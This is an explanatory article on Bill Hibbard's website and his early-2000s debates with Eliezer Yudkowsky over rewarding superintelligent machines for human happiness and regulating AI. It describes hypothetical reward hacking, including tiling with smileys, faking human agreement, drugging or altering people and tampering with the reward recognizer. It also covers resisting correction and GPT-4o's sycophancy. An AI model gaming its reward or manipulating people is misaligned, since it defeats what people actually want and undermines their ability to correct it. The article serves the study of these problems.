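# Bill Hibbard's website: early proposals for safe superintelligence and the disputes over them

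## Who Bill Hibbard is and what his website holds

Bill Hibbard is a computer scientist, retired from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who has written since 2001 about machines far more capable than any human, known as superintelligence. His own term is "super-intelligent machines". Before that he spent a career on scientific visualization, which turns large sets of numbers into pictures that scientists can explore. His personal page at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC) holds most of his writing on machine intelligence, along with saved emails, short stories and letters that newspapers rejected. Some of this material belongs to the first public arguments over how to make such machines safe. His main opponent in those arguments was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher whose writings on the subject later became much better known than Hibbard's.

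### From weather graphics to machine minds

Hibbard took a course on artificial intelligence in 1969, as a mathematics student at Wisconsin, but published nothing on the subject for three decades. He writes in *My Career at SSEC* (2006) that he lost most of the 1970s to alcohol and joined the center as a programmer in 1978, the year after he stopped drinking. Around 1980 he wrote a program that played the board game Othello. It was very easy to beat at first, but after it had played against itself for two weeks, nobody at the center could beat it. In a public talk, *How (Not) to Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hibbard said the experience taught him the power of machine learning.

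His professional reputation rests on graphics, though. ACM SIGGRAPH's *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, a collection of biographies from the main computer-graphics society's conferences, credits him as principal author of two systems, Vis5D and VisAD. Vis5D, begun in 1988, let meteorologists manipulate animated three-dimensional pictures of their weather simulations as they watched. In 1994, Hibbard and a colleague, Brian Paul, adapted it for a room-sized virtual-reality display and named the result Cave5D. VisAD, which handles almost any kind of numerical data, grew out of the doctorate Hibbard finished in 1995 at age 47. The Space Science and Engineering Center's *The SSEC Visualization Project* explains that the center gave both Vis5D and VisAD away over the internet. Hibbard believes Vis5D was the first open-source visualization system, and he had worked openly for years before he campaigned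 for openness in AI.

Hibbard began to study machine intelligence seriously in 2000, when he was already running VisFiles, a column in SIGGRAPH's newsletter *Computer Graphics*. In February 2001 he devoted the column to *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), his first publication on the subject. It was prompted by a popular keynote speech that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave at SIGGRAPH's conference in summer 2000. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought that too optimistic and wrote "within about 100 years", but by 2018 he was deferring to Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level machines. The magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan printed a translation of the piece in November 2001.

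In his farewell column, *Goodbye* (2003), Hibbard admitted that if he followed his instinct, every VisFiles column would be about machine intelligence. He predicted that machine learning would overtake graphics as the largest consumer of computing power, which it has. He retired in July 2004, at 56, with emeritus status, and kept an office and access to the center's computers. *On Wisconsin*, the university's alumni magazine, profiled him in 2018 as an "emeritus senior scientist" who had worked full time on the technology and ethics of AI since retiring.

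### What is on the site

The web address contains "~billh", which marks it as a personal page. In the mid-1990s Hibbard wanted official-looking addresses for his projects, but the people who ran the Space Science and Engineering Center's older weather software also controlled its web server, and they allowed him only personal ones. The introduction to *The SSEC Machine Intelligence Project* is in the first person singular, and Hibbard alone wrote 19 of the project's 21 listed publications, although its name sounds like a department with a staff.

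Hibbard keeps a second copy of the Space Science and Engineering Center project page on Google Sites, where that list is easiest to use. The list runs from 2001 to 2015 and gives a venue for nearly every item. Hibbard was still adding to the university pages in 2025.

The fullest account is on the page that Hibbard's other pages link to as "Singularity Notes". In this literature, the singularity is the moment when machines become smarter than people and human affairs change beyond recognition. Hibbard heads the page *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his joking name for the same event, and has kept a dated log there, newest entries mostly first, from February 2001 to at least June 2025. He logs papers, talks and interviews, recommends other people's articles, and is unusually frank about rejection. He lists sixteen letters to the *New York Times*, ten with their publication dates and six marked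 "not published". He also includes a paper that a 2009 workshop rejected and a 2023 article on AI transparency that both the *Times* and *The Guardian* turned down. The last entry in the 2025 copy links to a call for transparency by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

The site also holds *Götterdämmerung* (2001), a book draft subtitled "Dawn of the Human-made Gods" (the German word *Dämmerung* can mean either dusk or dawn). Hibbard had a version online by the time of the February column, which he described as a summary of the book. The version now on the site is dated 7 April 2001 and has 16 chapters. The printed book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, came out in 2002 with the same part titles and 20 chapters. The new chapters include one on the state of the art in machine intelligence and another on existing public policy for information technology.

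The website also holds Hibbard's correspondence. In May 2003 he posted his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to two email lists. He later added links to the web version, leading to the replies, his answers to them and the draft law that came out of the exchange. Yudkowsky's response, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), survives as a raw email with its headers, sent on 10 May, within a day of the critique's date. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) followed in December 2005 and addressed a newer plan to derive a machine's goals from a prediction of what humanity as a whole would want. In 2006 Yudkowsky asked for comments on a chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) links to three rounds of his feedback and two replies from Yudkowsky.

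To his credit, Hibbard kept his opponent's side in its original wording. But he chose what to link, left much of the 2003 discussion to the mailing list's own archive, and added his own commentary to the links, including a charge that the other side had "contempt for the democratic process". The emails are good evidence of what each man argued, but the commentary gives only Hibbard's view of the dispute.

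The site also includes *Message Contains No Recognizable Symbols*, a six-part story that Hibbard posted between 2007 and 2014. He set himself the rule that a human author cannot depict what superintelligent minds do or say, because we could not understand their languages.

### What reviewers and publishers saw

The site mixes reviewed research with columns, drafts and letters, and the project page puts much of it in a single list. The papers in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* have the strongest formal credentials. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) One of them, *Model-based Utility Functions*, is easy to mistake for a conference paper because Hibbard also gave two papers at the 2012 AGI conference, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*. It went online in November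 2011 and appeared in volume 3 of the journal in 2012. Its first page names the editor and shows that almost eight months passed between submission and acceptance.

Hibbard presented regularly at the AGI conferences from 2008 to 2014. He also spoke at workshops and symposia, which are usually easier to get into. A commercial academic press, Kluwer Academic/Plenum, published the 2002 book. Hibbard released the second book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, himself. He announced it in his log in November 2014 and posted it on his own site and a public archive of research papers. The project page still lists it as a "book draft", although a "First Edition" followed in November 2015. The 2001 column, which drew the most criticism, appeared in a newsletter with editors, but Hibbard was in charge of VisFiles and did not have to persuade anyone that the subject belonged there.

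A separate line of papers, from 2009 on, is about how to measure an artificial agent's intelligence as a number. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the logician Samuel Alexander described Hibbard's 2011 proposal as "of quite a different flavor" from its rivals. Alexander later returned to this work, and he and Hibbard published *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* in 2021. In his log, Hibbard credits the paper mainly to Alexander.

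The site is mostly reliable on dates and venues, with small errors. For example, the publication list gives "7(9)" for a 2014 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine that had reached volume 48 by 2005. Hibbard's summaries of his own results need more care. His log entry for *Model-based Utility Functions* says the paper "solves" the problem of wireheading, in which a machine raises its own reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. But the paper lists as a limitation that it argues from examples and does not prove the result for any broad class of machines. The log also links to a September 2012 note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, so the retraction appears on the same page as the claim.

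### How early these writings are

Others had seen a danger before Hibbard. His 2001 column discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from 1942, and the computer scientist Bill Joy's recent call to give up building intelligent machines altogether. Around 2001, writers began trying to say which goals a superintelligence should have and how its builders could instill them. Yudkowsky's long treatment of that question, *Creating Friendly AI*, dates from the same year as Hibbard's column. Two years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, argued that designers must give such a machine "human-friendly motivations" because it might become unstoppable.

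Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a nonprofit devoted to Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its researchers now expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024).

SL4 was an email list where people who took the singularity seriously, including Yudkowsky, argued about how it would happen and how to survive it. Hibbard sent his 2003 critique to SL4 and to an AGI list, and much of the debate that followed took place on SL4.

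Hibbard later worked with the institute despite the quarrel. In December 2012 it gave his *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its prize for the best AGI safety paper at that year's conference, and he became a research associate there the same month. The title page of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* lists both the institute and the university.

### The working vocabulary

A household thermostat can illustrate the four terms used in most of the technical dispute. Hibbard points out that even a thermostat contains a simple model of its surroundings. A thermostat that learns might get a point for every minute the sensor on the hall wall reads 20 degrees. Those points are its *reward*, the number a learning system is built to increase. In *reinforcement learning*, the thermostat tries running the boiler at different hours and keeps the patterns that earn more points over time.

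After a winter of this, it may have learned that the house cools faster in a wind and that the bedroom is always colder than the hall. Its *environment model* is this learned description of how the world works and what state the world is in. It can use the model to estimate things that no sensor reports, such as the temperature in the bedroom.

A *utility function* is a rule that scores possible histories or outcomes so that the machine can pick the action with the best expected score. The owner might use the points as the score, or might score each possible evening by how warm the people in the house would be, minus the cost of the fuel.

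In Hibbard's formal version, an agent sends an action to its environment at each step and receives an observation. All the actions and observations so far make up a history, *h*, and the utility function *u* assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent takes the action with the highest expected total of present and future utility, weighted so that the far future doesn't dominate the total. In a reinforcement-learning agent, each observation includes a reward, and *u(h)* is the latest reward.

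In 2001 Hibbard still wrote of the "emotions" or "values" that reinforce a machine's behavior, called reward in this report. He has always treated reinforcement learning as a broad framework rather than one particular algorithm. In 2006 he described it to Yudkowsky as a way of separating a machine's motives from its means of achieving them.

What we score makes little difference while the thermostat controls only a boiler. If it also controls a lamp next to the hall sensor, it can earn every point by switching on the lamp and leaving the house cold.

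## The 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness, and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2001, Hibbard proposed making superintelligent machines safe by rewarding them for human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would find an easier way to earn the same reward than making people happy. The dispute began in 2003, and other writers were still taking sides in 2015.

### From laws to rewards

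Asimov's three laws forbid a robot to injure people, require it to obey them unless that would cause injury, and let it protect itself only when doing so conflicts with neither duty. Hibbard thought no set of laws could make intelligent machines safe, because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In his 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he asked who would judge the hard cases. The laws would protect nobody if the machines were the judges, and the cases would soon become too complicated for humans to judge.

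Animals learn because eating feels good and injury hurts. Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine needs values of the same kind, so its builders can choose what it wants. He thought this alternative was more reliable than forbidding the machine to act on wants they had not chosen.

The builders begin with a fairly simple system and train it to tell happiness from unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They use supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers and the system adjusts itself until its answers match. The builders then freeze this recognizer and use its output as the reward for a much more capable machine, so that the reward rises when people are happy and falls when they are unhappy. The capable machine also learns to predict how happy people will be, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and those predictions count as reward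 too. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

Prediction matters because the result of an action may come long afterwards, with many other actions in between. A machine that can simulate the future can work out which actions caused the result, and it can weigh brief pleasure against years of misery. Hibbard thought recognizing human happiness was the easy part, and wrote in 2002 that it "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines to learn.

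Hibbard saw ways the plan could go wrong. A machine that maximized average happiness might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person, as a mother values each of her children, and to put its effort where people needed it most. A machine that loved people might also refuse to leave them alone. He proposed rewarding it when people wanted its company, so that it would try to be attractive without forcing itself on anyone.

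Above all, Hibbard thought the machine should have no interests of its own. He accepted in the 2002 paper that some self-interest would arise, since a machine designed to serve people well would try to improve itself. He considered this safe because the machine would value itself only as a means to human happiness. That is true only if the reward tracks human happiness, which Yudkowsky later disputed.

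One chapter of Hibbard's 2002 book is titled "Super-Intelligent Humans Must Love All Humans". He expected people to move their minds into machines eventually, and thought they would have to accept the same built-in love as a condition of doing so. In the column, he predicted that constant negative reinforcement would make them unlearn their selfish emotions.

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the frozen recognizer with one that keeps learning, because machine intelligence would change the world that the recognizer had to interpret. One set of learning processes recognizes humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgments. Another set controls what the machine does, and is rewarded for human happiness as the recognizer currently defines it. Hibbard also wanted the machine to give heavy weight to the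 long term and to count unhappiness more than happiness. The dead would stay in the total as maximally unhappy, so that killing a miserable person could never improve the score.

The recognizer in this design learns from the agreement of "the currently recognized set of humans", so its own output determines whose agreement trains it. If something that is not a person gets into the set, its approval helps to train the recognizer.

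### Mannequins and smiley faces

On 29 May 2003, Hibbard proposed on the SL4 list that the law require this reward in powerful learning machines. Yudkowsky answered the same day that a euphoria drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the rule. He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard replied the next morning that this described a crude reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. For example, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple reward for him, but nothing in his model of the world suggested drugging her or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

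This appealing answer doesn't address the objection. A machine with a good model of the world can predict what will make people happy, but it can equally well predict what will make the recognizer detect happiness. Where the two differ, the reward depends on the recognizer, and a better model makes it easier to find ways to trigger the recognizer without making people happy. Hibbard's marriage is evidence that a human can start from simple rewards and come to care about a person, but it doesn't follow that a machine would.

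Yudkowsky quoted the central paragraph of the 2001 column in the draft of his 2006 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing. He then told a story about a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections among many simple units. He gave the full story in a blog post, *Magical Categories* (2008). In it, researchers trained a network for the US Army on 50 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

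Yudkowsky admitted in the post that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. It illustrates the worry well enough but is poor evidence that such things happen. In the draft chapter, he then asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley as a smiling face, and whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if a superintelligence took its reward from that network.

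Hibbard (2006) made three complaints in an email of 5 June headed *Re: Two draft papers*. First, he said he had never proposed a network like the army's. Second, he argued that Yudkowsky should not have assumed a bad recognizer, because anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer better than any human at reading faces. Third, he said the 2004 design had replaced the idea Yudkowsky was attacking. In his public reply, Hibbard developed the second complaint, accusing Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a person.

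Yudkowsky (2006) replied to that email the next day that he meant a problem with supervised learning in general. A network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake with the tanks, and the mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. We also can't expect the machine to read its instructions and correct them, because "the AI *is* the code". While the machine is weak, it can't make a galaxy of smileys, so nobody can mark one as wrong. Once it can, human disapproval counts for very little against so many smileys.

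Yudkowsky also defended his choice of target. He had wanted a quotation from a peer-reviewed journal and thought he had found one, but it came from Hibbard's newsletter column.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

On 12 June, in a second reply, Yudkowsky (2006) separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. The first is telling a smiley from a human smile, which is trivial because the images differ. The second is classifying them, which means deciding whether both belong under "smile", and the images alone don't determine the answer.

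He illustrated the difference with two small sets of data. The trainer labels everything in the first set, and the machine meets the second only after it has become superintelligent. (A nanofactory, in this literature, is a machine that builds things molecule by molecule.)

| What the machine sees | If only human smiles count | If smileys count as well |
|---|---|---|
| First set: 3 human smiles, 6 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 1 car | 3 positive, 12 negative | 3 positive, 12 negative |
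| Second set: 2 human smiles, 3 smileys, 3 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 3 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | 2 positive, 16 negative | 5 positive, 13 negative |

Both rules fit every example the trainer supplied. A machine that has learned the looser rule counts both smileys and faces, even though it can distinguish between them.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calculated how many rules a learner could choose from. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images. A rule must mark each image as a smile or not a smile, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of the number of images. One labeled example eliminates half of them. After as many examples as people could provide, an enormous number of rules still fit, and the learner's built-in preference for some rules over others determines which it adopts.

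This answers the charge of contradiction, at least for the 2001 design. Hibbard wanted "relatively simple machines" to learn what happiness looks like, and builders to fix the result in place before making the more intelligent machine. The recognizer is therefore separate from the planner, so a planner that knows exactly what a human being is can still earn its reward from smileys if the recognizer accepts them.

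The datasets don't show that a machine would adopt the looser rule. Real learners favor some rules over others, and a trainer who had read Yudkowsky could include smileys among the negative examples. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when he considers what a powerful machine does with its recognizer. The machine searches for whatever scores highest, so a single gap is enough to defeat the plan, and the trainer has to close every gap in advance. The smileys are one example of how the plan could fail, not necessarily the likely result.

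In his second round of comments, on 7 June, Hibbard (2006) had already given up the frozen recognizer. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design that would keep relearning how to recognize people, count the dead as maximally unhappy, and model what gives each person lasting happiness. With the dead included, he was now willing to average people's happiness. Yudkowsky compared these conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

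Hibbard (2006) gave his best answer in his final round, on 15 June, when he argued that people disagree about borderline cases but agree well enough to understand one another, and that nobody thinks a molecular smiley is a human being. He said that if a machine earns its reward by agreeing with people about what things are, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn the human consensus. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize".

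Hibbard was right that machines can learn the consensus. Today's language models can distinguish a smiley from a person. But a machine receives people's agreement as a signal, and Yudkowsky had pointed out three days earlier that it could fake that signal. Instead of tiny smileys, it could make tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard quoted this passage in his reply and answered only that he had never endorsed neural networks as the way to achieve intelligence.

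The problem is worse than the speakers suggest. The part of the 2004 machine that acts in the world is rewarded according to the recognizer's output, so it gets more reward if the recognizer becomes easier to satisfy, and it could cause this by feeding the recognizer false agreement. Still, Yudkowsky went too far when he wrote that he saw "no relevant difference" between the designs. Unlike the frozen recognizer, one that keeps learning lets people correct early mistakes while the machine is still too weak to interfere.

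Yudkowsky also objected in *Magical Categories* that even if the recognizer worked perfectly and accepted only real human smiles, a machine with enough power would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. Training the recognizer better would not prevent this, because a smile is only a sign of what Hibbard wanted.

### Loosemore and MIRI take sides

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought Hibbard's reaction "quite reasonable" in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He blamed the smiley scenario on a picture of AI in which a machine reasons in explicit logical statements, pursues a written goal and treats its conclusions as beyond question. He called that last assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that an intelligent machine would know that its knowledge and reasoning can go wrong, so it would have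 strong reason to suspect an error if its programmers protested that its plan was plainly not what they had meant.

He also argued that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion human minds already worked in another way. He said that human brains settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once, and that a machine built that way would have no single goal statement whose failure could ruin everything.

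Loosemore is right that the catastrophe depends on the design. A machine that treated its reward as fallible evidence of what people want would behave differently from one that simply maximized it. But he doesn't separate mistaken beliefs from mistaken goals. A machine can doubt its beliefs about the world, and even know that its programmers meant something else, without having any motive to do what they meant. *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 report by Nate Soares for MIRI, gives the example that people understand that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction, but don't conclude they should stop using contraceptives. Loosemore's defense also fits Hibbard's machine badly, because Hibbard did propose a single kind of reward for everything the machine does in the world.

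Soares restated Yudkowsky's objection using animatronics, mechanical figures that imitate people. He asked readers to imagine scoring every possible future by the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size and their average moral worth. The reward in the 2001 design depends only on the number. A machine that maximizes that number has no reason to preserve size or moral worth, and the figures that take the fewest resources to make are small and have no moral worth. Soares thinks forbidding one trick at a time doesn't help much. If the builders insist on real humans, the machine may drug the people, and if the builders forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centers of people's brains directly.

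Soares retold the tank story as a "classic parable", but he also gave a better example. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a program they had set to evolve an oscillating circuit. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby machines. The program searched for a high score in the real world and found a method its designers hadn't considered, though it was not superintelligent.

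### What Hibbard conceded

In a footnote to the animatronics passage, Soares wrote that Hibbard "has since acknowledged this flaw", but he misread the note he cited, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, September 2012). In that note, Hibbard conceded that a machine would increase its reward by modifying humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He said this applied to every version he had published from 2001 to 2008, the last of which made "long-term life satisfaction" the goal. He still called the smiley claim an error, and said that admitting the "true error" had made it moot.

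These are different flaws. In the animatronics case, the recognizer accepts something that isn't a person. In the case Hibbard conceded, the recognizer works and the satisfied people are real, but the machine has altered them so that they are easy to satisfy. Soares's mistake is in the January 2015 version of his report. MIRI's *New report* (2015), the web page announcing the report, has linked to a revised version since May 2016.

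Hibbard conceded more in 2012 than he acknowledged. Yudkowsky's message of May 2003 had begun with the drug, and a drug is one way to make people easier to please. Hibbard had written in his 2002 paper that the real threat from intelligent machines was their power to manipulate society in ways humans could never understand. In 2012 he accepted that his own reward would give them a motive to use that power. By then he had a replacement design, in which the machine's goals were no longer a reward signal.

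### Training on human approval today

Developers now train language models with a reward that resembles Hibbard's. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because real users gave real approval, the case was closer to the failure Yudkowsky described in *Magical Categories*, in which the machine detects the sign correctly but the sign is a poor guide to what people need, than to a galaxy of smileys. Hibbard could fairly reply that people noticed the fault and corrected it, as his 2004 design was meant to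 allow. But Yudkowsky's argument was about a machine with the power to stop people from correcting it, which GPT-4o did not have.

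## The 2003 draft law for AI, and the argument over whether regulation could work

Even a flawless reward for human happiness protects nobody if the machine's owner decides to reward profit instead. Hibbard expected most owners to do that, so he treated safety as primarily a political problem. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged him to write a law that would help, and Hibbard attempted a draft.

### Who would choose the machines' aims

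In his critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines, Hibbard argued that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas but would not control them. Researchers publish their ideas, sell them or produce them for hire, and governments sometimes seize them. The most powerful machines would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", not on the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks, and whoever paid for them would choose what the machines were rewarded for. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, as earlier movements had done over dangerous products and pollution.

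Hibbard gave a longer-term reason in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He argued that societies have moved toward equal rights partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine that knew everybody could predict and manipulate whole economies and elections. Intelligent weapons would also let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

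Hibbard saw three possible policies. Bill Joy wanted society to give up the technology, but Hibbard thought people would want its benefits too much, and that secret projects would become easier as computers improved. The Singularity Institute and most of the SL4 list wanted no regulation. In a long message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0", a figure he didn't derive from anything. The third policy was regulation, which he called "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

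### The exchange of May 2003

The institute predicted in its guidelines that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle safety well. Hibbard answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also objected that the guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, so a rich organization could define them to suit itself.

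Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give a machine chosen values could give it values fair to the whole species. A machine built without that knowledge would do something else entirely, so people fighting over whose values to install were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

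He then listed six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all. Hibbard answered them on 11 May.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence means understanding long-term effects |
| Power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power depends on computers and algorithms, and powerful organizations will get the algorithms |
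| There will be no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI | His book discusses how AIs will be trained and evolve |
| Giving an AI any chosen morality is easy | He never said safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe | Government workers already regulate nuclear reactors |
| Officials can identify design choices on which builders and the public disagree, and the disagreement matters more than the builders' skill | Machines built for profit or military victory will enrich their owners or kill people |

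Hibbard's answer on inspection is his weakest. Engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail, but nobody in 2003 could examine a learning machine and establish what it would do once it became powerful, and nobody can do so reliably now. Yudkowsky's weakest point was his claim that anyone skilled enough to build a Friendly AI would be unlikely to use the skill for something "small and mean". Technical understanding doesn't make people generous. As Yudkowsky said, ownership matters little if builders can't control their machines' goals, but once they can, Hibbard's question about whose interests the machines serve becomes urgent.

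Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, thought the two sides mainly disagreed about how fast AI would advance. The institute was preparing for a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from modest machine intelligence to superintelligence through self-improvement. Hibbard's safeguards suited a soft takeoff, in which governments have time to act. Goertzel expected something in between and didn't find that reassuring.

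Hibbard agreed with the diagnosis. He expected years or decades to pass between the first truly intelligent machines and superintelligence, because people need decades of experience to mature and machines would also need a lot of it. He conceded that regulation would come too late in a very fast takeoff.

### The draft rule

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to advocates of regulation was to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said none of them had met the challenge so far. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and sent his answer on 29 May.

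Under his rule, anyone who built a learning machine that could reach a speed of N operations per second would have to make human happiness its only initial reward. A machine counts as learning if its responses to inputs change over time. A recognizer trained by experts in human behavior would score happiness, and courts would settle disputes.

Hibbard's guess for N was 10^15. He wanted a number high enough to exclude unintelligent programs and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. His guess was 25 times the speed of the computing facility he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. Harmless learning programs that needed more than N could be exempted on application, and inspectors would check how their owners used them.

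Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with private contractors, several competing designs, and enough money to draw talented people away from illegal work. In the looser version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that their work complied. In both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of every design.

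Hibbard proposed finding illegal projects through the chip factories, which are few and hard to hide. Manufacturers could build a lock into every chip faster than N divided by 1,000 or 10,000. The chip would stop working if it detected that it was part of a large cluster working on one problem without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and allow them only in inspected computing centers. Hibbard pointed out that the lock resembled a copyright-protection scheme he opposed. Police could also recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many experts, who might take bribes or quarrel.

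Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the limit and set up bodies to coordinate enforcement, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These measures had to work only until the singularity, when safe superintelligent machines would take over the job.

Hibbard also listed "wild cards" that could disrupt the plan. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build computers that could perform 10^30 operations per second. Goertzel's project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles, hire brilliant designers and build an unsafe machine in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

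A million PlayStation 2 consoles would expose a gap in the chip controls. Each could perform about 6 billion operations per second at its peak, far too slow to need a lock, but together they would exceed Hibbard's limit sixfold.

### Yudkowsky on Congress

Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half after Hibbard sent the draft. He argued that drugs or tiny mannequins could satisfy the required reward, and he attacked the idea of leaving the matter to a legislature. "There is no divine right of democracy", he wrote, adding that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. He gave Hibbard's rule as an example of the fatal mistakes that democracy would make.

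Yudkowsky added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence". He also said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

Yudkowsky was right about this particular rule. It would have forced every powerful learning machine to use a reward that Hibbard himself gave up in 2012, so they would all have had the same flaw. But a government could use the same licenses, inspectors and chip controls to enforce a better standard, or to stop development altogether. Yudkowsky himself came to support controls of this kind. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called on governments to track sales of advanced chips and to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI.

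### Speed limits and training totals

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. Both laws mainly require developers to assess and manage serious risks, publish safety information and report serious incidents. Neither specifies what reward developers should use.

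The numbers in these laws are totals, while Hibbard's is a speed. They differ as an odometer differs from a speedometer. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At that rate:

- One chip would need 10^10 seconds, or about 320 years, to reach the European threshold.
- It would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the Californian one.
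- To reach 10^26 in 100 days, a company would need nearly 12,000 such chips running at full speed, and more in practice because no cluster manages that.

Hibbard's rule would therefore cover a university laboratory that trained a small program on a single chip. With N at 10^15, his controls on sales would begin at 10^11 or 10^12 operations per second, and ordinary phones now exceed both figures. He thought chips running at 10^12 would be plenty for home use. Regulators would have to set N far higher or grant millions of exemptions.

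Training totals identify expensive projects much better, but they also go out of date. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model below that threshold isn't a frontier model under SB 53's definition, however capable it is. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, though another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the figure.

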